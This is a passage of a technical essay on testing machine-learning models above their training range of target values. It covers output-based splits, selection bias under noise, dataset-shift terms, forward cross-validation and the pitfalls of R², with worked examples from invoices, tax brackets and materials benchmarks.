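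Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, examined subsets of OOD test sets. Across 1,800 models that classify chest X-rays, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the full OOD set was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 OOD images, it was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on the subset. An algorithm chose these images to make the correlation as low as possible, but the researchers checked the result on models that the algorithm had not used. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets selected by the algorithm vary a lot in size. In a dataset of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest one made up only 6% of the OOD images.

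Negative correlations between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy can have several causes. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can produce them, but a table generated by a deterministic rule has no noise, so this cause does not apply. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines data from several sources, where the link between source and label changes after training. In-distribution accuracy on the worst-performing group did not reliably predict the corresponding OOD accuracy, but the size of the change predicted it well, with R² between 0.86 and 0.97.

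None of this is strong evidence about targets above the training range. Most of these studies concern classification, where the OOD test uses the same classes as the training data, so every correct answer is one the model saw in training. TableShift gives reason for caution, because the four tasks farthest from its trend are those where the distribution of labels changed most. An output-based split, which trains on rows with low targets and tests on rows with high ones, changes that distribution about as much as possible. In BOOM, a benchmark that tests models on molecules with extreme property values, in-distribution and OOD scores are only weakly linked.

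A trend across models with very different accuracies also can't be used to rank models that all score close to 100%. When D'Amour and colleagues compared 50 networks with almost identical held-out scores, the correlation between those scores and performance on the corrupted images was weak and could have been zero. When the data follow a deterministic rule and are plentiful, several models may score close to 100%.

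*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes checking for a linear trend without OOD labels by measuring how often pairs of networks agree on each of the two test sets. This check could mislead a tester whose models are all capped, because two capped rules trained on the same rows give the same wrong answer to every query above M.

### When new cases resemble the old ones

For many uses, extrapolation hardly matters, and a random split is the right test. *Can machine learning identify the next high-temperature superconductor?* (Meredig, Antono and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Netflix predicting which films a user will like. Most users resemble many others, and Netflix loses little if it predicts badly for the rare person with unique tastes.

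The same may be true of the shop. If it trains a model on 4,000 invoices and then makes 4,000 more sales from the same distribution, it can expect about one sale above the training range, so even the capped rule would work well. However, the capped rule's errors would all fall on the most expensive sales, and an average over all sales gives these no special weight. Prices also tend to rise over the years, and then the new sales no longer come from the old distribution.

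Some people use a model to find materials that outperform any in the existing data. Meredig and colleagues consider the search for superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance below a critical temperature. A higher critical temperature makes a material more useful. Their datasets contained many close relatives of a few compounds, so a random split nearly always left a relative of each test compound in the training set. The model could predict well by effectively looking up that relative's critical temperature.

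They therefore grouped the compounds by similarity and held out one whole group at a time. The compound YBCO belongs to the cuprates, a family of copper-based superconductors, and has an exceptionally high critical temperature. In ordinary cross-validation, with other cuprates in the training data, the model correctly predicted a high value. With the cuprates held out, it predicted that YBCO was probably a below-average superconductor. Both results measure the method accurately, but the first applies to chemists looking for another cuprate, and the second to chemists who don't yet know of any.

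### Stricter scores on a random split

A tester can also expose some failures by keeping the random split and requiring exact answers. On TabularMath's random splits, the network TabPFN v2.5 has a median R² of 0.999 but gets only 39.5% of answers right to the nearest integer. Since the targets contain no noise, the low exact score shows that the model has not recovered most of the rules, even without queries above the training range.

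A high exact score doesn't show that a model has learned the true rule. The capped rule gives the exact answer for every target up to M, so scoring it to the nearest cent instead of the nearest dollar would not lower its result on those rows. Only queries with targets above M can distinguish it from the true rule.

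## How deterministic rules differ from noisy data

An output-based split gives the tester queries above the training range. It works for the shop's invoices but not for the ten students' weights, where it changes the relation between height and weight that the model should learn. Suppose the tester trains only on students who weigh 160 pounds or less. Of the two students who are 69 inches tall, the split keeps the one who weighs 157 pounds for training and removes the one who weighs 162. Of the two who are 71 inches tall, it keeps the one who weighs 156 pounds and removes the one who weighs 169. In the full table, the taller pair is 3 pounds heavier on average, but in the training rows the taller student is a pound lighter.

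### Selecting on the target also selects on the noise

Take the rule y = x + e, where e is a random error from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and keep only the rows with y at or below a cut-off c. A row with input x survives only if e ≤ c − x, so the surviving errors no longer average zero. The average target of the kept rows at a given x is

E[y | x, y ≤ c] = x − φ(c − x)/Φ(c − x),

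where φ is the height of the normal bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point.

At x = c, only rows with a zero or negative error remain. Their average error is −0.399/0.5, or −0.80, so they average c − 0.80. At x = c + 1, only rows with an error of −1 or lower remain, and they average c − 0.53.

| Input x | Share of rows kept | Average target, kept rows | Average target, held-out rows |
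|---|---|---|---|
| c − 2 | 98% | c − 2.06 | c + 0.37 |
| c − 1 | 84% | c − 1.29 | c + 0.53 |
| c | 50% | c − 0.80 | c + 0.80 |
| c + 1 | 16% | c − 0.53 | c + 1.29 |
| c + 2 | 2% | c − 0.37 | c + 2.06 |

An ideal learner with unlimited rows, trained to minimize squared error, would predict exactly the values in the third column. Its curve follows the line y = x for low inputs, then bends below the line and flattens just under c. Between x = c and x = c + 1, the curve rises by only 0.27 instead of 1. The curve looks like that of a model that can't extrapolate, although the learner has described its training data perfectly.

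The held-out rows have the opposite bias, because rows with large positive errors are more likely to end up in the test set. At x = c, the true line gives c, but the held-out targets average c + 0.80, so the test would penalize even a model that had found the rule.

Both biases are proportional to the noise. With errors of standard deviation σ, the kept rows at x = c average c − 0.80σ. The students' weights scatter around the Penn State line with a standard deviation of about 8.6 pounds. At the height where the line crosses the cut-off, a cut would therefore lower the average by about 7 pounds. The test is still usable if σ is tiny compared with the queries' distance above c.

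A tester with two independent measurements of each target can avoid the problem by sorting on the first and using the second for training and scoring. The errors in the second measurement did not affect the selection, so they still average zero.

### Truncated regression

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s under the name truncated regression. *Sample Selection Bias*, an encyclopedia article, describes a study by Hausman and Wise (1977) of how education affects income among people earning less than $15,000. Well-educated people enter such a sample only if they earn unusually little for their education. The expected error therefore becomes more negative as schooling increases, so a fitted line understates how much schooling raises income.

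Greene (2005), in *Censored Data and Truncated Distributions*, analyzes the opposite case, where only rows above a cut-off remain. With normal errors, the slope of the average target among the remaining rows is the true slope times a factor between 0 and 1. In the example y = x + e, that factor is 0.63 at x = c − 1, 0.36 at x = c and 0.20 at x = c + 1. Greene adds that the bias of an ordinary least-squares line depends on the data, but in practice the line is usually too flat.

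There is a correction for a known cut-off. For a line with slope β and standard normal errors, the density of a kept target is

φ(y − βx)/Φ(c − βx),

and the analyst chooses the β that makes the observed targets most likely. The division by Φ accounts for the missing rows. However, this requires knowing the shape of the error distribution, and the encyclopedia article reports that a wrong assumption about it can cause a substantial bias when half the sample is missing. Standard training of a neural network or tree ensemble includes no such correction.

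Selecting on an input is much less harmful. If the researcher leaves out everyone with a lot of schooling, the fitted slope remains unbiased as long as a year of schooling has the same effect at every level. Greene says selection on y is the problem because it is selection "ultimately, on the unobservables, ε".

A deterministic rule has no noise term ε. If y = f(x), a row survives the cut exactly when f(x) ≤ c, which depends only on its inputs. The cut therefore changes the mix of inputs but not the target of any row, whether kept or held out. Cheng and colleagues describe holding out the largest targets as selecting inputs through the program that computes the answer, without changing the program.

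This holds only if the table includes every input that the rule uses. Suppose the shop's archive has no column for the tax rate, and three items each cost $180 after discount, with tax rates of 5%, 10% and 15%. Their final prices are $189, $198 and $207, which average $198. A cut-off at $200 removes the third item and lowers the average to $193.50. Sorting by the target, the final price, therefore also selects items by tax rate, which is noise to a learner without that column.

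### Covariate, label and concept shift

Three standard terms describe how training and test data can differ. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) complain that researchers use these terms inconsistently, and they propose definitions. They write P(x) for the distribution of the inputs, P(y) for the distribution of the target, and P(y|x) for the distribution of the target among rows with inputs x.

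In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. The shop starts selling more expensive goods but calculates prices as before.

In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) stays the same. Their typical setting is medical diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms. During an epidemic, more patients have the disease, but its symptoms stay the same.

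In concept shift, P(x) stays the same and P(y|x) changes. For example, if the shop added a $2 handling fee to every sale, the same base price, discount and tax rate would give a different final price.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues also note that selecting training rows based only on x can produce covariate shift, while selecting them based only on y can produce label shift. Tasche (2023) notes that reasoning about causes typically leads an analyst to choose one of the two models. Under a deterministic rule, an output-based split satisfies both models because it selects on y alone and y is a function of x, so the analyst need not choose.

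For noisy data, the same split is still label shift but no longer covariate shift. At x = c in the example above, the training targets average c − 0.80 and the test targets average c + 0.80, so P(y|x) has changed. P(x) has changed too. Moreno-Torres and colleagues write about problems where both change, "we currently consider them impossible to solve". That is too pessimistic when the analyst knows how the data were selected, since truncated regression handles one such case.

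Knowing the type of shift usually suggests a remedy. Under label shift, an analyst can weight each training row by q(y)/p(y), where q and p are the frequencies of its target in the test and training data. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) requires every label in the test data to have a positive probability in training. An output-based split breaks this condition for practically every query. For example, if the training data contain only invoices below $200, no weighting can add one for $432. Weighting rows by their inputs fails in the same way, because under a deterministic rule no input with a target above the cut-off appears in training.

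In *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) hold out molecules with rare property values, mostly those at the two ends of the distribution. They say this split is also known as "concept or label shift" and may also cause covariate shift, depending on the property. Most of their targets come from quantum-chemical calculations, which give one value for each fully specified molecule. For these targets, the split is a label shift but not a concept shift, because the calculation is the same for training and test molecules. It must also cause covariate shift, because molecules with different property values must differ in structure.

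Concept shift better describes their one experimental dataset, 4,200 measurements of how compounds divide between octanol and water. Measurement errors help push compounds into the tails, so P(y|x) differs between the two sets. This fits the looser definition in *GeSS* (2023), a benchmark for scientific data, which counts any change in P(y|x) as concept shift. Concept shift may also apply when a model is given an incomplete description of each molecule, for the same reason as with the missing tax column.

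Antoniuk and colleagues cite Liu, Chan and Yu's *The Efficacy of Pre-training in Chemical Graph Out-of-distribution Generalization* for the phrase, but that paper treats concept shift and covariate shift as distinct. Antoniuk and colleagues also use the term "complement distribution" from Farquhar and Gal's *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* (2022), which distinguishes four meanings of "out-of-distribution". "Complement distribution" seems the better name, because the test set is the part of the distribution that the training set leaves out.

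### Whether low-output rows determine the rule

Even when sorting does not change the rule, the remaining rows may not be enough to identify it. Without an assumption about the rule, they are never enough, because the capped rule and others like it fit every row up to the cut-off, however many rows there are.

Assumptions change this completely. A linear rule in k inputs,

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ,

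has k + 1 unknown numbers, and each row gives one equation. So k + 1 rows determine the rule if they are in general position, which for two inputs means that the three points do not lie on one line. For temperatures there is one input, so two rows suffice. If 0°C is 32°F and 10°C is 50°F, the slope is 1.8 and the intercept 32, and 100°C must be 212°F.

Two rows are far from enough when the readings are noisy. The prediction for 100°C is ten times the second reading minus nine times the first. If each Fahrenheit reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the prediction's error has a standard deviation of √(100 + 81), or about 13.5 degrees. Without noise, the distance of the query from the data does not affect the prediction's accuracy.

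Even a large number of rows can fail to determine the rule if they aren't in general position. Under y = 3x₁ + 4x₂, the rows (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), which lie on one line, have targets 11, 22 and 33. The rule y = x₁ + 5x₂ gives the same three targets, but for the query (10, 2) the first rule gives 38 and the second gives 20. A fourth row off the line, such as (1, 1) with target 7, rules out the second rule, which gives 6 for that row.

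The shop's rule isn't linear in its inputs, but multiplying it out gives

y = p − pd + pt − pdt.

A learner could assume that the price is a weighted sum of the eight products 1, p, d, t, pd, pt, dt and pdt. Eight unrounded invoices determine the eight weights if their equations are independent. Those invoices can all be below $200, and the weights still give the correct price for the $500 item with a 20% discount and 8% tax, which is 500 − 100 + 40 − 8, or $432. A ninth invoice can check the rule, because a rule of the wrong form would almost certainly predict the wrong price for it.

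### A tax bracket above the cut-off

Such a check covers only the region where there are rows. Consider an income tax of 10% on income up to 50,000 and 30% on any income above that:

y = 0.1x for x ≤ 50,000

y = 5,000 + 0.3(x − 50,000) for x > 50,000.

Suppose a learner trains only on tax bills up to 5,000, so every taxpayer in the table earns 50,000 or less and owes exactly 10% of income. The rule y = 0.1x fits all the rows without error, whether there are a thousand or a million. For an income of 80,000, it predicts a bill of 8,000, but the correct bill is 5,000 + 9,000 = 14,000.

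The rows fit a flat 10% tax just as well as a tax with a second rate of 20% or 45%. The flat tax is the simplest of these, so the learner is not to blame for choosing it. A person with only this table would probably make the same mistake.

If the table also contained two bills from the upper bracket, such as 8,000 on an income of 60,000 and 11,000 on 70,000, it would be enough to work out the whole rule, assuming there are only two brackets. The tax rises by 3,000 over 10,000 of income, so the upper rate is 30%, and that line meets the 10% line at the threshold of 50,000. A cut-off of 11,000 instead of 5,000 would therefore make the same rule a reasonable test of extrapolation. To choose the cut-off sensibly, the tester has to know where the rule branches. Cheng and colleagues mention that some of their programs reach high outputs through a discrete branch, so their tables may have the same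 problem.

### Telling the causes of failure apart

A model's errors above the training range can come from noise, missing information, or a fault in the model itself, namely an inductive bias that favors the wrong function.

Noise is the easiest to rule out. If the tester has the program that produced the targets, running it twice on the same inputs shows whether the targets are noisy. If the tester has only a table, rows with the same inputs but different targets show that there is noise or a missing column. Finding no such rows is weaker evidence that there is no noise, because hardly any two rows match in a table with many columns.

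Cheng and colleagues write that because their targets contain no noise, "every error is attributable to the predictor". This doesn't quite follow, because a noise-free table can still lack the information needed to answer a query, as in the tax example. No predictor could then do better than guess.

The training data are missing information if two plausible rules, such as the flat tax and the two-bracket tax, give the same outputs on every training row but different outputs on the queries. Both rules must be plausible, because otherwise the capped rule would prove that information is always missing.

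A tester can show that the rows contain enough information to answer the queries by finding another method that answers them correctly from the same rows. Cheng and colleagues report that, of their 100 tables derived from school arithmetic problems, symbolic regression answers every high query exactly in 72, and TabPFN v2.5 in 2. They conclude that the failure of models like TabPFN is "one of inductive bias, not of information". This conclusion holds for those 72 tables if "information" means the rows plus an assumption that the rule is a short arithmetic formula. Symbolic regression would most likely fail on the tax table too, because it would return y = 0.1x.

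A method's success shows that the data are enough to recover the rule only if the method had no outside knowledge of it. Cheng and colleagues also gave the tables to a language model, but their prompt named each task by its number in a public collection of problems, and the model might have recognized some of them. Symbolic regression received only the numbers, so its success is better evidence.

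Failure by every method proves much less. For 23 of the 100 tables, every formula-fitting method failed, which could be because the information is missing or because the right formula is hard to find. In a table based on a competition problem about a walker's speed, symbolic regression got 1 of 26 high queries right, while a polynomial in the inputs and their reciprocals got 20. Here again, the tester can read the program to see whether some branch applies only above the cut-off.

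The effect of adding training rows depends on where they come from. More rows below the cut-off average out random errors, but they don't remove the bias from selecting on the target. They also provide no information about a bracket that starts above the cut-off, and they don't necessarily change a model's inductive bias. Going from 128 rows to 2,048 raised TabPFN's exact accuracy on high queries by only 0.4 percentage points.

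Rows from beyond the cut-off are harder to interpret. Antoniuk and colleagues added some held-out molecules with extreme property values to the training data of Chemprop, a network that reads a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds. Its errors on the remaining extreme molecules fell for seven of eight properties, even when the added molecules made up only about 4% of the data. The researchers attribute the exception, the dipole moment, to inputs that lack the molecule's three-dimensional electronic structure.

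New rows with extreme targets extend the training range, so many of the remaining queries stop being extrapolations. This could explain the improvement on the other seven even if the original training set contained all the necessary information. A tree ensemble trained on the shop's invoices would also improve if someone added a few sales above $400, although the invoices below $200 already contained enough to work out the rule.

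## How to split a dataset by its output values

When a fixed rule produced the data, a tester can turn an ordinary table into a test of extrapolation by choosing which rows to keep out of training. The steps are:

1. Sort the rows by target, from lowest to highest.
2. Hold out the top share, such as the highest 20%, as queries.
3. Train the model on the remaining rows and score it on the queries.
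4. Return to the full table, hold out the same number of rows at random, and train and score the model again.

A low score in step 3 could mean the model fails above the training range, or that it can't learn the rule from so few rows. The random split in step 4 helps distinguish these two explanations. Cheng and colleagues apply both splits to the same 128 rows.

### Ten invoices

Here is the procedure on ten invoices that follow the shop's pricing rule, already sorted by final price and rounded to the nearest dollar:

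| Base price | Discount | Tax rate | Final price | Output-based split | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10% | 8% | $49 | train | train |
| $60 | 0% | 5% | $63 | train | train |
| $90 | 25% | 5% | $71 | train | train |
| $160 | 50% | 5% | $84 | train | query |
| $100 | 10% | 10% | $99 | train | train |
| $125 | 20% | 8% | $108 | train | train |
| $220 | 40% | 5% | $139 | train | query |
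| $150 | 0% | 8% | $162 | train | train |
| $180 | 10% | 10% | $178 | query | train |
| $200 | 15% | 10% | $187 | query | train |

In the output-based split, the training range is $49 to $162, and the two queries are $16 and $25 above the top of that range. In the random split, the training range is $49 to $187, and both queries are well inside it, as is usual with a random split.

The inputs of the two high queries are less unusual than their targets. Their base prices, discounts and tax rates all lie within the training ranges, because the $220 item sold at a 40% discount. The inputs are therefore inside the box but outside the convex hull, since only one training row has a tax rate of 10%.

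### Variants

Xiong, Cui and colleagues (2020) call the basic procedure forward holdout in *Evaluating explorative prediction power of machine learning algorithms for materials discovery*. They had in mind a chemist looking for a material with a higher value of some property than any known material has. If the chemist wants a lower value, the tester sorts the data the other way and tests the model on the low end.

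A single cut gives one score, which depends on where the cut happens to fall. Their k-fold forward cross-validation uses many cuts. The tester divides the sorted rows into k equal folds, trains on the lowest and tests on the next, then trains on the lowest two and tests on the one after, and so on. With five folds of two invoices each, the rounds are:

| Round | Training prices | Queries |
|---|---|---|
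| 1 | $49–$63 | $71, $84 |
| 2 | $49–$84 | $99, $108 |
| 3 | $49–$108 | $139, $162 |
| 4 | $49–$162 | $178, $187 |

Every row outside the lowest fold serves as a query once, for a model trained only on lower folds. The early rounds have very little training data, so Xiong and colleagues suggest setting a minimum size for the training set. In most rounds, the queries have targets from the middle of the data, which is a less obvious drawback. With 100 folds, only the last of the 99 rounds tests the top 1%, and that round has little effect on the overall error.

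A query just above the cut-off may also have a near-duplicate just below it, such as a compound that differs by a trace of one element. The m-step version leaves a gap of m − 1 folds between the training rows and the queries. With m = 2, the first round above would train on $49 and $63 and query $99 and $108, skipping the fold in between. As m went from 1 to 3, the mean absolute error of a random forest (an average of many decision trees) rose from 0.28 to 0.37 electronvolts (eV) per atom. The forest was predicting formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements.

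A tester can also hold out both ends. To show why a new method was needed, Xiong and colleagues trained models on the middle 80% of formation energies and tested them on the lowest and highest 10%. A random forest and a neural network that had performed almost the same on shuffled data now performed clearly differently. The two ends should be scored separately because they can test a model in different ways. Under the shop's rule, for instance, only the low end is guaranteed to give queries outside the convex hull.

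Antoniuk and colleagues use a more general version in BOOM. They estimate how common each property value is with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on every molecule's value and averages them:

p̂(y) = (1/(nh)) Σ φ((y − yᵢ)/h).

Here φ is again the normal bell curve, and h sets its width. They hold out the molecules whose values have the lowest density. This is 10% of the data for eight properties from QM9, a public collection of calculations on small molecules, and 1,000 molecules for the two calculated properties in a collection of 10,206 molecules. They randomly draw an in-distribution test set from the rest (10% for QM9 and 5% for the smaller collection) and train on what remains.

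For a distribution with a single peak, the lowest densities are in the tails. But if a shop sells mostly snacks at around $5 and appliances at around $400, selecting the lowest-density prices may also select its few $100 lamps, which are rare but well inside the training range. Selecting rare values suits a benchmark about unusual molecules, but a plain cut-off is better for testing only targets above the training range.

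Some test sets deliberately mix high and ordinary targets. Du and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling the critical factors in crystal structure graph representation*, train on materials from the lower 90% of target values. Half of their test set comes from the top 10%, and the other half from the same range as the training data. This tests one trained model on both kinds of query, as BOOM also does. The comparison is cleaner than with the random split in step 4, where the second model trains on some of the high-target rows, so the training set changes along with the queries. However, the random split shows how well the model could do if trained on the full range. The two halves of a mixed test set need separate scores, since a model that gets every ordinary query right and every high one wrong would otherwise score 50%.

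### Choices that change the result

The size of the held-out share determines how far the queries are from the training data. The table below compares two price distributions for a large archive. In the first, prices are spread evenly between $0 and $200. In the second, they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $100, so low prices are common and a few are very high.

| Share held out | Even prices: cut-off and average query | Exponential prices: cut-off and average query |
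|---|---|---|
| 20% | $160 and $180 (13% higher) | $161 and $261 (62% higher) |
| 5% | $190 and $195 (3% higher) | $300 and $400 (33% higher) |
| 1% | $198 and $199 (0.5% higher) | $461 and $561 (22% higher) |

Holding out the top 1% of prices hardly tests extrapolation if the prices are evenly spread, but if they have a long upper tail, the model must predict prices well above those in the training set. A small share also provides few queries unless the table is large. In a table of 128 rows, the top 5% is six queries and the top 1% is one. A large share provides more queries but leaves fewer training rows, and it may remove every row in an upper tax bracket from the training set.

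The number of folds has a similar effect in forward cross-validation. When Xiong and colleagues tested a random forest on formation energies, its forward error was 0.35 eV per atom with 10 folds, 0.19 with 100 and 0.18 with 500. Its error in ordinary cross-validation stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 at all three settings. They chose 100 folds because the result changed little beyond that. Forward errors from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same number of folds. It would also help if testers who use a single cut-off reported results for two or three different shares.

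When targets tie, the same value can appear in both the training and test sets. If the $178 invoice had also come to $162, there could be a $162 invoice in each set, and a model that always answered with the largest training price would get the test invoice right. In the 100 tables that Cheng and colleagues derived from school arithmetic problems, 96.2% of queries have a target above every training target, and the others tie with the largest one. Always answering with the largest training target gets 3.9% of queries right on average. In one table it gets all of them right, so that table doesn't test extrapolation.

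Ties also make the split harder to reproduce. Cheng and colleagues sorted with the default method in numpy, a Python library. This method can order tied rows differently in different versions. A stable sort, which keeps tied rows in their original order, would fix this. To avoid separating tied rows, the tester can move the cut-off to the nearest gap between two different targets, even if the share is then 19% or 22% instead of 20%. If the score rounds answers to integers, the targets on either side of the gap must round to different integers.

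The tester should also measure how far the inputs moved. Cheng and colleagues count a query as in range if its main inputs are inside the box. In the 100 arithmetic tables, 82.3% of the high queries were in range, and in 33 of the tables all of them were. In 13 tables based on competition problems, the average was 74.0%. They conclude that the split tests extrapolation in the output under a mild shift of the inputs.

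A random split also leaves some queries out of range. With 102 training rows and four independent inputs that have no ties, about 8% would be out of range, so sorting probably causes a smaller shift than the 17.7% found here suggests. However, the box is a lenient criterion, as the two invoices with a 10% tax rate show. Scoring the queries in range and out of range separately, as Cheng and colleagues do for their formula-fitting methods, helps to show whether unusual inputs explain the errors.

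### Which rows to use for tuning

Tuning a model's settings on a random validation set favors the settings that interpolate best. Antoniuk and colleagues generally tune on 10% of the training data. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by using fixed settings for every table.

In one experiment, Antoniuk and colleagues tuned Chemprop on the extreme test molecules themselves to find out how much tuning could help. Its error on those molecules fell by 60% for density, but for most properties the improvement was not enough to make it generalize well. These figures are best read as an upper limit on what this tuning could achieve, since a chemist looking for new molecules would not have their properties to tune on.

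A better approach is to hold out the edge of the training data for validation. Garcia and Naets (2025) developed this method, called leave-boundary-out, in *Beyond Limits* for engineers who use regression models to predict how new designs will perform. It relies on a model's settings mattering more outside the region of the training data than inside it. Two settings that look equally good on a random validation set may give very different predictions at the boundary.

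The method was tested on synthetic data and then on four problems from mechanical, process and materials engineering. It consistently improved extrapolation compared with ordinary validation, but made interpolation somewhat worse. It usually selected simpler models. It also narrowed the gap between methods that follow a trend and those that rely on nearby training points and are in principle less suited to extrapolation.

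Garcia and Naets dealt with new regions of the inputs, but the idea also applies to outputs. With the ten invoices, a tester could train on the lowest six, choose settings by the error on the $139 and $162 invoices, and retrain on all eight before testing on the top two. The validation step then resembles the final test without using any of the test answers. The improvements that Garcia and Naets found may not carry over to outputs, though, because settings that work $50 above one cut-off may not work above the next.

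*MOT-SR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to choose between equations that language models propose for a dataset. The system marks out a box in the middle of the training data using percentile limits on each input. It then judges each equation by its error inside the box, its error on the training rows outside the box, and its length. It does not use the test data for this.

### Splitting by inputs instead

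A tester can also choose which rows to hold out by their inputs, but this generally doesn't control where the targets fall. In the table above, holding out the two highest base prices would make the $220 and $200 items the queries. Their final prices are $139 and $187, and the highest final price left in the training set would be $178, so only the $187 item would require an answer above the training range.

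Leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation, which Meredig and colleagues applied to superconductors, holds out one group of similar rows at a time. Because the number of groups is arbitrary, the tester repeats the procedure with several numbers of groups and reports the median and spread of the results. Xiong and colleagues object that a chemist's data don't come in clusters, and that a model should be judged by whether it can find a material better than the best one known. The objection is fair when the aim is to find a record value, but not when the aim is to make predictions for an unfamiliar kind of material, whatever its value.

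Witman and Schindler (2024), in *MatFold*, provide software for making a series of such splits on materials data. The milder splits hold out entire crystal structures or chemical formulas, and the stricter ones hold out every material made of a particular set of elements, or every material containing a given element. Others use crystal symmetry. They tried several of these splits on 1,670 calculated energies for removing an atom from a crystal, many of which came from the same crystal. The average error on a random split was about 30% lower than on held-out sets of elements. When they held out single elements, the error was about 2.5 times the random-split error.

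A split that sounds difficult may still test only interpolation. The most extensive evidence comes from *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, which reports more than 700 tests on three large databases of calculated properties. Each test held out all materials that shared a feature, such as an element, a row of the periodic table or a type of crystal symmetry. In one database, a neural network that represents crystals as graphs predicted formation energy with an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the held-out elements. XGBoost, a much simpler tree ensemble, did so for 68%. When the researchers held out symmetry groups instead, the neural network's R² was above 0.95 in every test.

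These scores are surprising because the training data contained no compound of the missing element. The researchers attribute the scores to the models' use of properties such as electronegativity to describe elements, which places a missing element among familiar ones. To check this, they plotted the materials in two dimensions according to the models' input or learned features and measured how densely the training data covered each test point. Well-covered regions contained 92% of the test points when they held out all materials with five or more elements, and 93% when they held out the fifth row of the periodic table.

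Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were the main exceptions. With oxygen held out, 87% of the test materials in one database were outside the covered regions, and R² for those materials was close to zero. With hydrogen held out, the error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold even as the training set grew from about 10,000 to a million materials.

The coverage figures are less certain than the scores. Balestriero and colleagues showed that two-dimensional plots can make outlying points look like interior ones, so 92% may be too high. Still, the plots did separate well-predicted materials from badly predicted ones, which suggests that they capture real differences between materials. The target values seem to have overlapped too. XGBoost, like other tree ensembles, effectively can't predict beyond the range of its training targets, so an R² above 0.95 means that few of the held-out materials can have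 had energies far outside that range. Most of these tests therefore provide little evidence about extrapolation in the output.

Even so, an input-based split is the right choice when a model will face new kinds of input. Witman and Schindler's users want to screen compounds made of elements that don't occur together in the training data, so a random split underestimates the error they will see. *Prediction-domain adaptive evaluation* (2026) describes a similar range of situations in environmental mapping, from areas well covered by measurements to areas with none. The shop's owner should hold out the invoices with the highest tax rate if the shop opens a branch where the rate is 12%, but those with the highest final prices if it starts selling more expensive goods.

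Length tests and compositional tests differ from both of these. In a length test, the model is trained on short sequences and tested on longer ones. For example, it might train on sums of three-digit numbers and be tested on sums of ten-digit numbers. A compositional test uses new combinations of familiar parts, such as a verb and an adverb that both appeared in training but never together.

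## How to score predictions above the training range

In the split of the ten invoices by price, the two queries cost $178 and $187. Suppose a model predicts $179 and $188. Both predictions are above every training price and the gap between them is right, so the model has followed the trend, and its R² is 0.95. But both customers would pay $1 too much, so its share of correct prices is zero.

### How a high R² can hide wrong answers

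Suppose a model returns ŷ = y + 1 for each of n queries with integer targets. Every squared error is 1, so the errors add up to n. The squared distances of the targets from their mean add up to nσ², where σ² is the variance of the query targets. Therefore

R² = 1 − n/(nσ²) = 1 − 1/σ².

The two invoices have a variance of 20.25, which gives an R² of 0.95. The integers from 0 to 100 have a variance of 850, which gives an R² of 0.999. Cheng and colleagues use this case to show that R² can approach 1 even when every answer is wrong.

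Rearranging the definition of R² gives the typical error behind any value of it:

RMSE = σ√(1 − R²).

An R² of 0.99 means the RMSE is a tenth of the standard deviation of the true values. If that standard deviation is 5, the RMSE is 0.5, and answers off by more than that round to the wrong integer. If the errors are normally distributed, about 68% of answers would round correctly. Prices spread evenly between $0 and $200 have a standard deviation of about $58, so the same R² means an RMSE of about $5.80, and only about 7% of answers would round to the right dollar.

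R² can also be very low when nearly every answer is right. With 26 queries, one error larger than 5.1 standard deviations of the true values makes R² negative, even if the other 25 answers are exact.

### Why R² is not comparable across splits

R² divides the model's squared error by the variance of the test targets, and an output-based split changes that variance. Take targets spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a model with an RMSE of 5 everywhere:

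| Test targets | Variance | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 (all rows) | 833 | 0.97 |
| 80–100 (top fifth) | 33 | 0.25 |
| 0–10 and 90–100 together | 2,033 | 0.99 |
| 90–100 only | 8.3 | −2 |

The model is equally accurate in all four rows, so a fall in R² from 0.97 on a random split to 0.25 on an output-based split is not evidence that its errors have grown. Its R² would be negative on a slice of targets less than about 17 units wide. For this reason, *Skaling* (2026), which fits formulas for how language models improve with size and training data, reports R² only for interpolation. Its extrapolation sets contain few points from a narrow range, and R² on them was often small or strongly negative, so it uses percentage errors for those sets.

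The third row shows the opposite problem. When a test set combines both tails, the mean falls in the gap between them, far from every target, so the variance is very large. A model trained on targets from 10 to 90 could predict 10 for every low query and 90 for every high one, never leaving the training range, and still have an R² of 0.98 on the combined tails.

Antoniuk and colleagues found that the models that did badly on extreme molecules mostly behaved much like this. Their predictions formed an S when plotted against the true values. The models could tell high values from low ones but could not predict values outside the training range. BOOM therefore uses binned R², the average of the R² values in the lower and upper tails. The model that answers 10 or 90 has an R² of −3 in each tail, so its binned R² is −3.

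Binned R² solves the pooling problem, but it can still be low in a narrow slice even when the errors are small relative to the full scale. The model with an RMSE of 5 scores −2, although an error of 5 on a scale of 100 may be good enough for many purposes. Averaging the scores for the two tails can also hide a difference between them, since 0.8 and −0.8 average to zero. Antoniuk and colleagues describe the score as a check on correlation, but R² also penalizes a constant offset. In a tail 10 units wide, predictions that are all 10 too low have a correlation of 1 with the targets but an R² of −11.

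Pooling also inflates R² in forward cross-validation, where Xiong and colleagues combine the predictions from all rounds before scoring them. With evenly spread targets and 100 folds, a method that always predicts the largest target in the current training set is never off by more than one fold's width, so its pooled R² is above 0.999. This explains how a random forest could reach an R² of 0.93 on formation energies without ever predicting a value above its training range.

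### Which baseline to compare with

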